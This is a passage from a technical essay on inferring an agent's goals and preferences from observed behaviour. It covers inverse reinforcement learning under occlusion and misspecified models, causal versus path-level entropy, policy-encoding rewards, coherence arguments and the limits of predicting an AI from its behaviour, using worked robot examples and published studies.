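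The last row keeps the original priors over goals and changes only the assumption about routes. The choice between the path-level formula of maximum-entropy IRL and the step-by-step softmax can have a similar effect. If the two charger routes that miss the junction share their first step, switching from the path-level formula to the softmax raises the charger's posterior to 0.51 and lowers the mail room's to 0.44. So two observers with the same photograph and the same priors over goals can disagree about the goal because they chose different standard planners.

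The figure of 3/4 also depends on the rule for the camera, which here counts every step the robot spends at the junction. In an earlier workshop version of their paper, Chandra and colleagues described an algorithm that counts repeat visits this way. The published version gives a route the same credit however long the agent stays at the spot. Under that rule, standing at the junction would have a likelihood of 1/4 and would only tie with the mail room.

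A second photograph, taken at another step of the same trip, can identify the robot's goal. If it also shows the robot at the junction, the goal must be to stand there, however low that goal's prior was, because a robot heading for the mail room or the charger passes through the junction in one step. If it shows the robot somewhere else, the posterior for standing at the junction drops from 0.05 to 0.02.

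Photographs from separate trips shift the posteriors more slowly. After two trips with one photograph each, both at the junction, the posteriors are 0.64 for the mail room, 0.16 for the charger and 0.19 for standing at the junction. After four such trips, standing at the junction leads with 0.72, which is reasonable for a robot that appears there in four random photographs. But the calculation assumes that a charger robot chooses its route afresh on each trip. If it always takes the same route, the charger's posterior after two trips is 0.37 rather than 0.16.

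### Inferring a goal from one snapshot

The number of possible routes grows quickly with the size of the building, so nobody can add them all up for a realistic case. Lopez-Brau and colleagues, whose method Chandra and colleagues improve on, used rejection sampling. They drew a starting point, simulated a trip to the candidate goal, and kept the trip only if it passed through the place where the observer saw the agent. Most simulated trips miss that place, and even in a seven-by-seven grid with two possible starting points, they used more than 300,000 trips for each goal.

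Chandra and colleagues start from the sighting at x instead. They simulate one path forward from x to the goal and another backward from x to a possible starting point, so every sample passes through x. They choose likely earlier steps more often than unlikely ones, then reweight the results to keep the estimate correct on average. The technique comes from computer graphics, where programs trace light backward from the camera because most rays from a lamp never reach the camera.

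With ten samples per goal, the new method came much closer than rejection sampling to the answer that each would reach with many more samples. In a grid where the agent could have started anywhere, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.054 for the new method and 0.159 for rejection sampling. In a harder task, an alarm interrupted an agent that was spelling a word with lettered blocks, and the observer had to guess the word from the unfinished stacks. There the errors were 0.358 and 0.985. Chandra and colleagues describe their method as up to 30,000 times more efficient, but this compares ten samples with the 300,000 that Lopez-Brau and colleagues used. On the two-door grid, rejection sampling with ten samples already had an error of only 0.063, compared with 0.026 for the new method.

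They also asked 200 people in each experiment to make the same judgements, and the people's answers correlated strongly with the model's. This supports the formula as an account of how people infer goals from snapshots. It is weaker evidence that the inferred goals are right, particularly for an AI system, because people and the model may share assumptions about how agents move that don't hold for that system.

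### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

An observer can sometimes infer a goal without seeing the agent at all. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that enters a room where a person has been living and finds an unbroken vase in the middle of the floor. If the person had not cared about the vase, they would probably have walked into it and broken it by now, so the robot can infer that it should avoid the vase too.

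The calculation sums over everything the person might have done in the previous T steps that would have left the room in its current state. Shah and colleagues derive a maximum-likelihood version of the method, but their experiments add a Gaussian prior over the reward weights. The robot then acts on a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the reward its owner specified.

They tested this in small grid worlds with known physics and hand-written features. When the robot was given the person's starting point, it behaved as intended in five of six tests. It avoided the vase, did not break a toy train, and inferred from two apples in a basket that it should pick more. The best of three comparison methods fully succeeded in three tests.

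The sixth test put the vase far from the person's shortest path. The method inferred that the person was almost indifferent to the vase, and the robot broke it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the known starting point with a uniform distribution over all states, the robot avoided the vase. The robot behaved better with less information about the past because the method now considered trips on which the person would have had to walk around the vase. However, the person never made those trips. Given the true starting point, the intact vase is no evidence about the person's preferences, so it is reasonable to infer near-indifference. The robot broke the vase because it treated a lack of evidence as permission. A prior that people usually dislike broken vases would have fixed this more directly.

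Shah and colleagues conclude that the distribution over starting points needs no particular care. That fits most of their tests, but in this one the choice of distribution determined whether the vase survived. They are more cautious about T, the length of the unseen past. Suppose an indifferent person would break the vase on half of all trips across the room. An intact vase would then be twice as likely with a careful person as with an indifferent one after one trip, and 32 times as likely after five, so overestimating T exaggerates how much the person cares. With the apples, overestimating T understates how much the person wants them, because someone who picked only two in 100 steps can't have wanted them much. In the experiments, a robot given too large a T still learned what to avoid, but was worse at inferring what to do.

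### Filling in a gap in the route

Robots that learn by watching people face a milder version of the problem, since they see most of the demonstration but lose parts of it when something blocks the camera. Bogert, Lin and colleagues showed in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data* (2016) that a method ignoring the hidden parts may learn no weight for a feature of the reward that matters only in those parts.

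Their alternative, expectation-maximisation, starts from a guess at the reward. It works out how probable each way of filling the gap would be under that guess, and uses those probabilities to average the feature counts. It then refits the reward to the averaged counts, and repeats both steps until the reward stops changing. The procedure can settle on a poor answer that no small change improves, so Bogert and colleagues ran it from several random starting guesses in their simulations.

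In one simulation, a drone watched a fugitive cross a grid in which forest hid some squares. With up to 50 observed trips, a maximum-entropy method that ignored the hidden squares never learned the fugitive's preferences properly. Expectation-maximisation eventually brought the error to zero, as did an earlier method that uses only the visible squares. The earlier method requires the same squares to be hidden on every trip.

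Their other test used a real robot arm. A person sorted 24 balls into two bins by colour, handling the soft clay ones gently. Cameras recorded the movements but not the force of the grip. The arm then sorted the balls using what each method had learned from that single demonstration. The method that ignored the missing data damaged 11 balls, and the earlier method damaged 5. Expectation-maximisation damaged none, and neither did a control method for which the researchers supplied the grip the person used.

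This worked because gentle handling takes longer and the observer's model included that fact, so the duration of each movement was evidence about the hidden grip. If the person had handled every ball at the same speed, the visible data would have been much weaker evidence of their grip, and the result would have depended more on how the method filled in the hidden part of the path.

Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, also sum over the hidden parts, but they put a Gaussian prior on the reward weights and look for the most probable reward. Their method also allows for errors in the camera's observations. They recorded 12 demonstrations of a person sorting onions, with about four hidden states in each, and a robot then sorted 50 artificial onions. Of the onions it rejected, 92 per cent were blemished, compared with 61.5 per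 cent using an extended version of expectation-maximisation. It caught 77 per cent of the blemished onions, compared with 64 per cent using the other method.

We can't credit the whole improvement to the prior, because the two methods also differ in how they model the person's choices and how they search for an answer. The test sets differed too, with the robot facing 30 blemished onions in one run and 25 in the other. The experiment supports the combined method, but doesn't show how much of the gain would remain without the prior.

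A gap at the end of the path causes a different problem, because the missing part may show what the behaviour was for. In *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks correctly predicts their behaviour on 99 per cent of the days. An observer who leaves before day 100 never sees this model make a wrong prediction, so nothing they observe would lead them to correct it.

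### A locked door

An observer who sees the entire route can still be wrong about the alternatives. Steinhardt and Evans list several such mistakes. If an observer wrongly thinks an agent could have taken some action, they may conclude that the agent values not taking it. An agent may also lack information that the observer has. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may seem to have wanted a walk, when they wanted a drink and didn't know it was closed.

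The robot's building has two routes to the mail room, a short one through a door and one along a corridor that takes four more steps. The robot takes the long route. It may want to deliver the mail quickly, with each extra step making a route worth 1 less to it. Or it may like the corridor enough to make the long route worth 2.2 more overall than the short one. With α = 1 and both routes open, a robot in a hurry would take the long route only 1.8 per cent of the time, while a robot that likes the corridor would take it 90 per cent of the time. The trip is therefore 50 times as likely if the robot likes the corridor. Even if that goal has a prior of only 1 per cent, its posterior is 34 per cent after one such trip and 96 per cent after two.

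But the door is locked, and the robot knows it. Both robots would go the long way every time, so the true likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior should have stayed at 1 per cent. A lower prior would only delay the mistake. An observer who starts with a prior of one in a million for the strange goal will give it a probability of 0.86 after four trips.

A small change to the observer's model of the building gives much better results. If the observer allows a 5 per cent chance that the door is permanently locked, and keeps the 1 per cent prior for the strange goal, the posterior probability of the strange goal is 12 per cent after one trip, peaks at 14 per cent after two and falls to 7 per cent after ten. After two trips, the observer is 86 per cent sure that the door is locked.

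A short cut can cause the same error. If the observer knows about a new passage that isn't on the robot's map, the robot will seem to prefer the long way round. If only the robot knows about the passage, the observer may infer the wrong destination. Suppose that at the original fork, a service passage now makes the right branch the best way to the mail room, so a mail-room robot turns right nine times in ten. After seeing a right turn, an observer who doesn't know about the passage will put the probability that the robot is heading for the charger at 0.95, while one who does will put it at 0.67, slightly below the prior of 0.70.

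In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer an agent's preferences, false beliefs and biases together. They find that when false beliefs and biases are possible, a few actions often fail to identify a single set of preferences. This uncertainty is better than being certain about the wrong goal.

### Options the agent did not have

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study an observer's mistakes about what the agent could have chosen. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet. An observer who thinks the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

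The observer can detect some mistakes of this kind in its model when the agent does something it thought impossible, such as reaching the mail room sooner than any known route allows. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should then fall back on a safe default. The observer gets no such warning when a door is locked, because it already counted the long way as a possible route.

Freedman and colleagues measured the damage by simulating a person who demonstrated a route across a grid containing lava. The person chose the best route from one set of routes, while the observer assumed a different set. The researchers then compared how well a robot did when it learned with the wrong set and with the right one. They call the loss from using the wrong set regret, and averaged it over 24 cases for each type of mistake. The prior over rewards was uniform and included the true reward, so a poor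 prior could not account for the difference.

When the best route was in both sets, mean regret was almost zero. When the person lacked the best route and the observer's set contained all of the person's options plus others, as with the locked door, mean regret was 0.228. When the person lacked the best route and the observer had also left out some of the person's real options, mean regret was 2.059. The median was zero for every type of mistake, so a few very bad cases produced the 2.059 average, the worst with a regret of about 24.7.

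The disasters can happen when the person's choice is the worst option on the observer's list. In one case, the person had only two poor routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The observer's list omitted the other poor route and included several routes that were shorter and had less lava than the chosen one, so the observer concluded that the person wanted a long route with plenty of lava, which is the opposite of the truth.

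Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set of assumed options. Their results support this as a way to avoid the worst errors, but an observer who assumes more routes are open will also mistake more locked doors for open ones. Because the experiment used random sets, it provides little evidence of how often each kind of mistake happens in practice.

### Information missing from the record

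The agent may also have known something that the observer's records leave out. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL may conclude that B is better and that the doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. The data are equally consistent with the doctors always choosing correctly. Benac and colleagues say that the choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the records or the doctors more.

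With one decision per patient, both explanations predict treatment A a quarter of the time, so observing more patients won't distinguish them. Observing two decisions for each patient can help. If a patient's blood pressure stays the same, a doctor who reads it will give the same treatment twice, so a quarter of patients will get A both times. If the doctor chooses A by random error, only a sixteenth will. This test works only if the errors are independent, because a doctor who is consistently wrong about certain patients would produce the same pattern as one who reads their blood pressure.

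Benac and colleagues trust the doctors, and ask how much missing information it would take to make their actions look optimal. Their method first fits one reward function to all the recorded behaviour. It then keeps that function fixed and finds the smallest adjustments to the reward in each episode that explain the remaining choices. In a navigation task where a hidden fact determined whether the agent went left or right, ordinary IRL predicted 67.9 per cent of the actions around the turning point, and the adjustments raised this to 99.6 per cent. In another task, where two independent hidden facts determined two turns, the adjustments were more than twice as large.

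Benac and colleagues also applied the method to intensive-care records, where the adjustments raised accuracy from 63.2 to 89.4 per cent. This figure should be read with caution because the method fits the adjustments to the same actions it then predicts. When they hid everything except the time, accuracy still reached 90.2 per cent. The size of the adjustments is more informative. They averaged 13.7 when only the time was visible and 5.6 with the full record, which suggests that the recorded measurements explain a good part of what the doctors did. But the method can't show whether the remaining adjustments reflect facts the doctors knew or mistakes they made, because it assumes that the doctors were close to optimal.

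### Repairing the prior or the model

A better prior over goals fixes the junction example. The observer was right about the routes and the camera, and the likelihood favoured the goal of standing at the junction only because someone had tailored that goal to the photograph. Giving the goal a prior of 1 per cent was enough to correct this, and further photographs could still outweigh this prior if the robot really did stand there.

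To interpret the locked door case correctly, the observer needs a better model of the building. Each trip adds misleading evidence that the robot likes the long corridor, so the observer will eventually believe it does, however low the fixed prior for that goal, as long as it is above zero. Setting the prior to exactly zero would prevent this, but the observer would then never recognise a robot that did like the long corridor. Here, as with the shopper's peanuts and the missing blood pressure, finding out what the agent could do and what it knew helps more than thinking harder about which goals are plausible.

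An observer who can freely add hidden facts to the model, such as locked doors, can defend any goal. If the robot goes to the charger every day, the observer can still claim that its goal is the mail room and that someone keeps locking the door. Hidden facts therefore need priors too. These are often easier to justify than priors over goals, since a building manager can say how many doors are usually locked. For an AI agent working on a computer, the equivalent hidden facts are file permissions, available tools and the documents it has read, and its developers can log most of these.

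Observers can also change the situation and watch again. The observer who allowed for a locked door gave the strange goal a probability of 0.14 after two trips. Suppose they now unlock the door and make sure that the robot's map shows it is unlocked. If the robot takes the short way on its next trip, that probability falls to 0.02, and if it still goes the long way, it rises to 0.89.

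## What does a policy reveal that a physical trajectory does not?

When the observer unlocks the door and watches the robot again, they see a little more of its policy. But each trip still shows the robot's actions in only a few states, and where it ended up may have depended on luck. An observer who confuses a trajectory with a policy can therefore mistake a chance outcome for one the robot chose, or assume that the robot would always act as it did on one occasion.

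### Separating choices from outcomes

For a robot with goal g, the probability of a trajectory is

P(trajectory | g) = P(first state) × [product over all steps t of π_g(a_t | s_t) × P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)]

Here π_g(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the robot's policy picks action a_t in state s_t, and P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), the world's dynamics, is the probability that the world then moves to state s_{t+1}. An observer who knows the dynamics and sees every action can compare two goals by dividing one likelihood by the other. The first state and the dynamics are the same for both goals, so they cancel, leaving only the probabilities of the robot's actions. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that when a program fits a reward function by maximum likelihood, the dynamics likewise add only a constant to the log likelihood, and this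 constant doesn't affect which reward fits best.

For example, suppose the robot can take a ramp or a ledge. The ramp leads to the mail room 90 per cent of the time and to a ditch the other 10 per cent, while the ledge always leads to the ditch. The robot's goal is either the mail room or the ditch (perhaps to inspect the drain), and it takes the best action for its goal with probability 0.9.

| What the observer sees | Likelihood if mail room | Likelihood if ditch | Evidence |
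|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, then mail room | 0.81 | 0.09 | 9 to 1 for mail room |
| Ramp, then ditch | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 to 1 for mail room |
| Ledge, then ditch | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 to 1 for ditch |
| Robot in the ditch, action unseen | 0.19 | 0.91 | 4.8 to 1 for ditch |

If the observer sees the robot take the ramp, where it lands does not change the inference. If they see only that it landed in the ditch, they have to add up the probabilities of the routes it could have taken, most of which go along the ledge. With a prior of 1 per cent that the ditch is the goal, the posterior is 4.6 per cent for an observer who saw only the landing and 0.1 per cent for one who also saw the ramp.

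The dynamics cancel only if the observer knows them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the ramp is broken and always drops the robot into the ditch, and that the robot, but not the observer, knows whether it is broken. With a broken ramp, both actions lead to the ditch, so the robot has no best action and picks at random regardless of its goal. A trip up the ramp that ends in the ditch now favours the mail room as the goal by only 2.2 to 1, while a trip that reaches the mail room still favours it by 9 to 1. Where the robot lands is now informative because it is evidence about whether the robot's action could affect where it ended up.

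Even known dynamics affect the likelihoods indirectly, because the robot uses them to plan. For example, a robot heading to the mail room takes the ramp because the ramp usually works.

### How a model can mistake luck for preference

The path-level formula of maximum-entropy IRL has to change when actions have random outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues handled this by imagining that someone had settled the outcome of every possible action in advance, applying their formula to each such world, and averaging. This was generally too hard to compute. They therefore assumed that randomness in the world has little effect on behaviour, which gives a simpler formula:

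P(path) ≈ exp(reward of the path) × [product of the dynamics along the path] / Z

The assumption did no harm in their taxi study, because they modelled the road network as deterministic, but it causes large errors on the ramp. If reaching the goal is worth 2.44, a softmax robot with α = 1 chooses correctly nine times in ten. For a robot bound for the mail room, the path formula gives relative weights of 10.3 to "ramp, then mail room", 0.1 to "ramp, then ditch" and 1 to "ledge, then ditch". It therefore predicts that the robot will fall on only about 1 per cent of its ramp trips, although the ramp fails 10 per cent of the time whatever the robot's goal. An observer who uses the formula and sees a robot fall from the ramp will treat this as evidence of almost 10 to 1 that it wanted to be in the ditch, when it is actually evidence of 9 to 1 that it wanted to reach the mail room.

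The exact version that Ziebart and colleagues couldn't compute would also give the wrong answer here. Averaging over settled outcomes amounts to assuming that the robot knew beforehand whether the ramp would hold. If it knew the ramp would fail, it had nothing to choose between, so its choice is no evidence for either goal and the ratio is 1.

More data don't solve the problem. Over many trips, a robot bound for the mail room reaches it 81 per cent of the time, falls from the ramp 9 per cent of the time and takes the ledge by mistake the other 10 per cent. If we fit the path formula to these trips, it reproduces the 81 per cent but predicts that the robot takes the ledge on 17 per cent of trips. The fit counts most of the robot's bad luck as bad choices, which lowers the estimated value of the mail room from 2.44 to 1.65.

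Gleave and Toyer trace the error to how the formula treats an improbable event. The formula multiplies the exponential of a path's reward by the probability of each event along it. An event of probability p therefore only subtracts log(1/p) from the path's reward, as if the agent could make the event happen by giving up that much reward. In their example, an agent can reach a goal by a safe two-step path or try a shortcut that works half the time and otherwise gives a reward of −100. Success is worth 1, so the shortcut is worth −49.5 on average. But the formula subtracts only log 2, or about 0.7, for the lucky outcome, so it predicts that an agent that discounts delay steeply enough will take the shortcut.

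The same mistake arises in planning. In the approach known as control as inference, a programmer writes down a probability model of trajectories, conditions it on success, and reads off which actions the agent would have taken. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that finding the best policy for a reward and finding the reward behind a policy then become two queries to one model, so a flaw in the model affects both. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the flaw. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of the agent's actions, as it should, but it also changes the dynamics, because successful trajectories tend to be lucky ones. The value of an action comes out as

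Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log [average of exp V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the value of the next state and the average is over the states that might follow. The exponential lets the best outcome dominate. A 1 per cent chance of a prize worth 10, with nothing otherwise, is worth 0.1 on average, but this formula values it at 5.4. An observer who uses the formula to interpret a robot that prefers a certain 1 to this gamble will conclude that the robot doesn't care much about the prize.

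### The causal correction

Levine's remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed and let only the policy change. The value of an action then becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + [average of V(s′)]

so the prize is worth 0.1 again. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, had already reached this formula from the direction of IRL. They noted that an agent in a world with chance doesn't learn how an action turns out until after taking it, so future states can have no influence on earlier choices. Their method still looks for the most random behaviour that matches the demonstrations, but it measures randomness by causal entropy, the sum of the uncertainty in each action given only what has happened so far. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses the word "causal" in the same sense, to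 exclude any use of information from later in the trajectory.

Gleave and Toyer show that the correction removes a bias towards actions with uncertain outcomes. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the world's responses, so a method that maximises the total favours actions simply because their outcomes are uncertain. For example, suppose two actions are equally good, but the first has a certain outcome and the second leads to one of two places with equal probability. Maximising the entropy of the whole trajectory gives the second action a probability of two thirds, while maximising the causal entropy gives each action one half.

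For a robot bound for the mail room, the causal version assigns the ramp a value of 0.9 × 2.44 = 2.2 and the ledge a value of 0. It predicts that the robot will take the ramp nine times in ten, and a fall from the ramp again favours the mail room by 9 to 1. When nothing is left to chance, the causal and path-level versions are identical, so the correction keeps the original treatment of routes that share a first step.

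Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also prove that the causal version minimises the worst-case error of an observer who predicts each action from what has happened so far, given the feature averages and the dynamics. They tested it on a simulated helicopter, using five noisy demonstrations of hovering, each 100 steps long. An earlier method, which looked for a reward that made the demonstrations optimal, produced a poor controller because no such reward existed. The controller from the causal method did at least as well as the demonstrator. This is good evidence that the method can learn to hover from an imperfect pilot, but not that it found the pilot's real reward.

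Whether the causal formula is right also depends on the agent. Some AI systems choose actions by predicting what would come next in a trajectory that ended well. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) cites theoretical and experimental evidence that these systems fail when outcomes depend partly on chance, because their training data include trajectories that ended well by luck. The optimistic formula may describe such systems better than the causal one.

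Karwowski and Douglas describe a second fault that does not require chance. In their example, a runner chooses between a ridge trail and a forest trail. The ridge trail later forks, with one branch leading to the finish and the other into a chasm. The forest trail also forks, but both branches lead to a slower finish that counts as success with probability 3/4. A runner who will choose correctly at the fork should take the ridge. But a system that conditions on success while assuming its later choices will be random gives the ridge a value of 1/2 and takes it only 40 per cent of the time. An observer who assumed ordinary planning might wrongly conclude that the system dislikes ridges.

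### One trajectory, many policies

Even an observer who knows the dynamics, uses the right planner and sees every action still has only a trajectory. Suppose the building has ten forks with two branches each, and a policy always takes the same branch at a given fork. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 possible policies. A trip through three forks rules out all but 128 of them. Those 128 all fit what the observer saw, and they cover every combination of choices at the other seven forks. For a robot whose input is a camera image, there are too many unseen situations for anyone to test them all.

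A trajectory therefore doesn't show what the robot would do in most situations, and the observer predicts the rest by assuming a goal. These predictions depend on which goal the observer picks, and some goals that fit the trajectory perfectly give no sensible predictions for other situations.

The extreme case is a policy-encoding reward, which extends Lazzati and Metelli's centroid to every state and pays the agent for doing exactly what it does anyway. For a policy π that always takes one particular action in each state, it is

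R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

No policy can receive more than 1 per step, and only π receives 1 at every step from every state, so π is the unique best policy for this reward. The construction works for any π. For example, a robot that only twitches left or right, in an apparently random sequence, perfectly maximises the reward that gives 1 for each twitch in that sequence.

Such a reward has a very high likelihood. Suppose the robot chooses between ramp and ledge 20 times and takes the ledge twice by mistake. If its goal is the mail room, the probability of this sequence is 0.9^18 × 0.1^2, or about 0.0015. If the reward is given only for this exact sequence and the planner is perfect, the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio favours the contrived reward by about 670 to 1, and with twice as many trips and the same rate of mistakes, it would do so by over 400,000 to 1.

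An observer who writes such a reward to fit one trajectory can expect it to fail on the next, since the robot will make its mistakes at different moments. They can write another to fit both trajectories, but they can't use it to predict future behaviour. But a reward that encodes the complete policy correctly predicts the robot's behaviour in every state, including those that never arise, so no further observation of that policy could be evidence against it. Watching for longer helps the observer choose between the 128 policies, but each of them has its own policy-encoding reward. Observers who want to reject these rewards usually penalise them for their complexity, which requires a prior.

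### The dispute over coherence

The twitching robot features in a dispute about whether an observer can know in advance that a highly capable AI system will behave as if it had a goal. The argument that an observer can know this rests on coherence theorems. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that if an agent's preferences between gambles over a set of outcomes satisfy four axioms, the agent chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. An agent that violates the axioms can suffer avoidable losses. Suppose a robot will use a little charge to move from the mail room to the printer, from the printer to the charger, and from the charger back to the mail room. If it can't recharge, it will keep circling until its battery is flat. Training tends to remove such waste, so proponents conclude that a sufficiently optimised system will look like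 a maximiser of expected utility.

Critics accept the conclusion but say it is empty because the theorem doesn't specify what an outcome is. If outcomes are whole histories of the world, the circling robot may prefer histories in which it circles, and the twitching robot may prefer histories with exactly those twitches. Every possible sequence of actions then maximises some utility function, so knowing that a system maximises one doesn't help us predict what it will do.

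Defenders answer that the argument was always about states of the world at a single moment. This restriction excludes some behaviour. If the robot's utility depends only on which room it is in, and it can stay where it is, it should go to its favourite room and stop. It would accept constant circling only if it liked all the rooms equally and didn't mind losing the charge. Defenders can also point out that exact indifference has zero probability under any continuous distribution over reward functions, but such a distribution is itself a prior.

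However, the theorem doesn't require outcomes to be momentary states, and many ordinary goals aren't about them. Someone who wants to play a whole song won't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest. The restriction is also difficult to apply, because a real robot's clock and memory change as it moves, so it never returns to exactly the same state. Unless the observer decides that these differences don't matter, no series of moves counts as a circle. The robot's beliefs could also justify its circling, since it may have started out with the strange belief that mail appears after the hundredth lap.

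A more promising reply is to keep whole histories but group them by the features that some optimising process, such as training or a human designer, could plausibly select for. No such process is likely to select for the exact order of a robot's random twitches, so histories that differ only in that order go into the same group. A utility function over groups gives those histories the same utility, so the twitching robot no longer counts as maximising anything in particular.

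This reply works by adding an empirical claim about which goals agents come to have. In Bayesian terms, it gives a prior of zero to every utility function that depends on the order of the twitches. The critics agree that nobody would build a robot with such a utility function, but they correctly point out that we know this from facts about people and training, and that no theorem about rational choice can establish it.

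### What interventions add

Some interventions can provide evidence against a policy-encoding reward, but they have to change the conditions under which the robot acquires its policy. Putting the robot in a new state is not enough, because its complete policy already covers every state. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a definition of agency on this idea. Roughly, agents are systems whose policies would have been different if their actions had had different effects.

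Suppose the developers swap the effects of the ramp and the ledge before training, so that the ledge usually leads to the mail room and the ramp always leads to the ditch. If the newly trained robot takes the ledge, then the original training produced ramp-taking because of where the ramp led. The reward that gives 1 for taking the ramp predicts that the robot will still take the ramp, so this result would count against that reward. A device that twitches the same way whatever its twitches cause would not be an agent under this definition.

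Kenton and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure for drawing causal diagrams. Each variable, such as the robot's action or the place where it lands, is paired with a second variable for its mechanism, the rule by which it responds to its causes. The mechanism behind the robot's action is its policy. The experimenter alters one mechanism at a time and records which others change in response. If the policy changes when the effects of the ramp change, the action may be a decision. To find the decision's goal, the experimenter checks whether the policy still responds to a variable once that variable no longer affects anything else. A robot that values mail only because deliveries bring it battery charge will stop responding to changes in the mail room once deliveries no longer bring charge, but one that values delivery for its own sake will keep responding.

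The developers learn more from these experiments about the training process than about the finished robot. Training that rewards deliveries could produce a robot whose only goal is to take the ramp, and after the swap it could produce another whose only goal is to take the ledge. The policy adapts from one training run to the next, although neither robot has the goal of delivering mail. To learn about a finished robot, the developers have to tell it that the ramp and ledge have changed places and see what it does, which reveals another part of its policy. A sceptic can also write a larger contrived reward function that favours whatever policy training would produce under each set of conditions.

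To use the procedure, someone must also choose the variables in advance and be able to alter each mechanism separately. This is realistic for a small simulated world, but retraining a large model for every arrow in a diagram would be very expensive.

### How far behaviour predicts behaviour

Developers who can't run the experiment may still hope to predict how a system will act in a new situation from how it acted in old ones. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much can be predicted under generous assumptions. They assume that the AI acts as though it had a world model, a set of causal mechanisms that may differ from the real ones, and that it chooses whatever maximises its expected utility under that model. They also assume that the AI is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in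 the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer knows the utility, a number between 0 and 1, and has unlimited data on what follows each decision.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Treatment 0 works for 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 for 60 per cent. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40 per cent of patients had before. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree exactly about everything observed so far and disagree about what happens next:

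| Success rate | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, without the second drug | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first world model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second world model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second will choose treatment 0. The observer knows exactly what the AI is trying to achieve but cannot tell from its observed behaviour which model it has.

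Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision whatever the AI's world model, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. Their first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability when an intervention fixes some variable at a value z. If success is all or nothing and the AI receives no other information about the case, the observer can rule out decision d* if and only if there is another decision d for which

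P(z and success, under d) + P(z and failure, under d*) > 1

This is because patients who would have had blood pressure z anyway show how each treatment does at that level. For the other patients, the observer has to allow for the possibility that the AI expects d always to fail and d* always to succeed. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for ruling out treatment 0 and 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 for ruling out treatment 1, so the observer can't rule out either. If the decision doesn't affect z, the sum can exceed 1 only when z already held in more than half of the observed cases. The observer can therefore make firm predictions only about changes to a value that was already fairly common.

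The other theorems vary what the observer knows:

- If the AI is also grounded in environments where someone has already fixed some of the variables, the bounds become tighter.
- If the AI learns that some mechanism has changed but not how, the observer can never rule out any decision.
- If the AI and the observer also know how the inputs are distributed in the new environment, the observer can sometimes rule out a decision again. In the medical example, knowing that 90 per cent of the new patients have the blood pressure in question is still not enough.
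- Behaviour never shows whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well had they belonged to another group. Every pattern of behaviour is consistent with a belief in perfect fairness. Beliefs about harm are easier to narrow down.

Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions, most importantly here the assumption that the observer knows the utility. Suppose the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90 per cent of the time when that measure indicates success. The observer can still place limits on the AI's preferences, but they are wider. In the original example, the AI might have expected treatment 1 to do worse than treatment 0 by at most 0.4, and with the unknown notion of health this limit rises to 0.64. If the observer assumes nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the measured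 one, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out.

These results are worst cases over all possible world models, including very odd ones. In practice, predictions will often do better than the theorems guarantee, because the observer considers some world models more plausible than others. Bellot and colleagues suggest assuming part of the causal structure to tighten the bounds. An observer who wants to predict an AI's behaviour in a new environment therefore needs assumptions about its beliefs as well as its goals.

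### When nobody has marked the agent

Every calculation so far starts from a list of states and actions, which physics does not provide. A complete physical record of the corridor would contain the movements of particles, and someone would have to decide which particles make up the robot and which of their movements count as its actions.

Two observers who agree about every physical fact and have the same prior over goals can still draw opposite inferences if they place the agent's boundary differently. Suppose the robot drives up the ramp and falls into the ditch. One observer draws the boundary around the robot's computer, so its action is the command to take the ramp, and the trip favours the mail room by 9 to 1. The other draws the boundary around the robot and the ramp together, so arriving in the ditch is itself an action. If this observer also assumes that the agent takes its best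 action nine times in ten, the same trip favours the ditch by 9 to 1.

A physical record also contains no counterfactuals. To learn what the robot would have done with a flat battery, an observer needs to identify the program its hardware is running and work out what that program does with that input. But with enough freedom to interpret physical states as steps in a computation, someone could claim that the water in the ditch is running the robot's program too. A theory for identifying agents in physical systems therefore has to explain why the robot's computer is running the program and the water is not.

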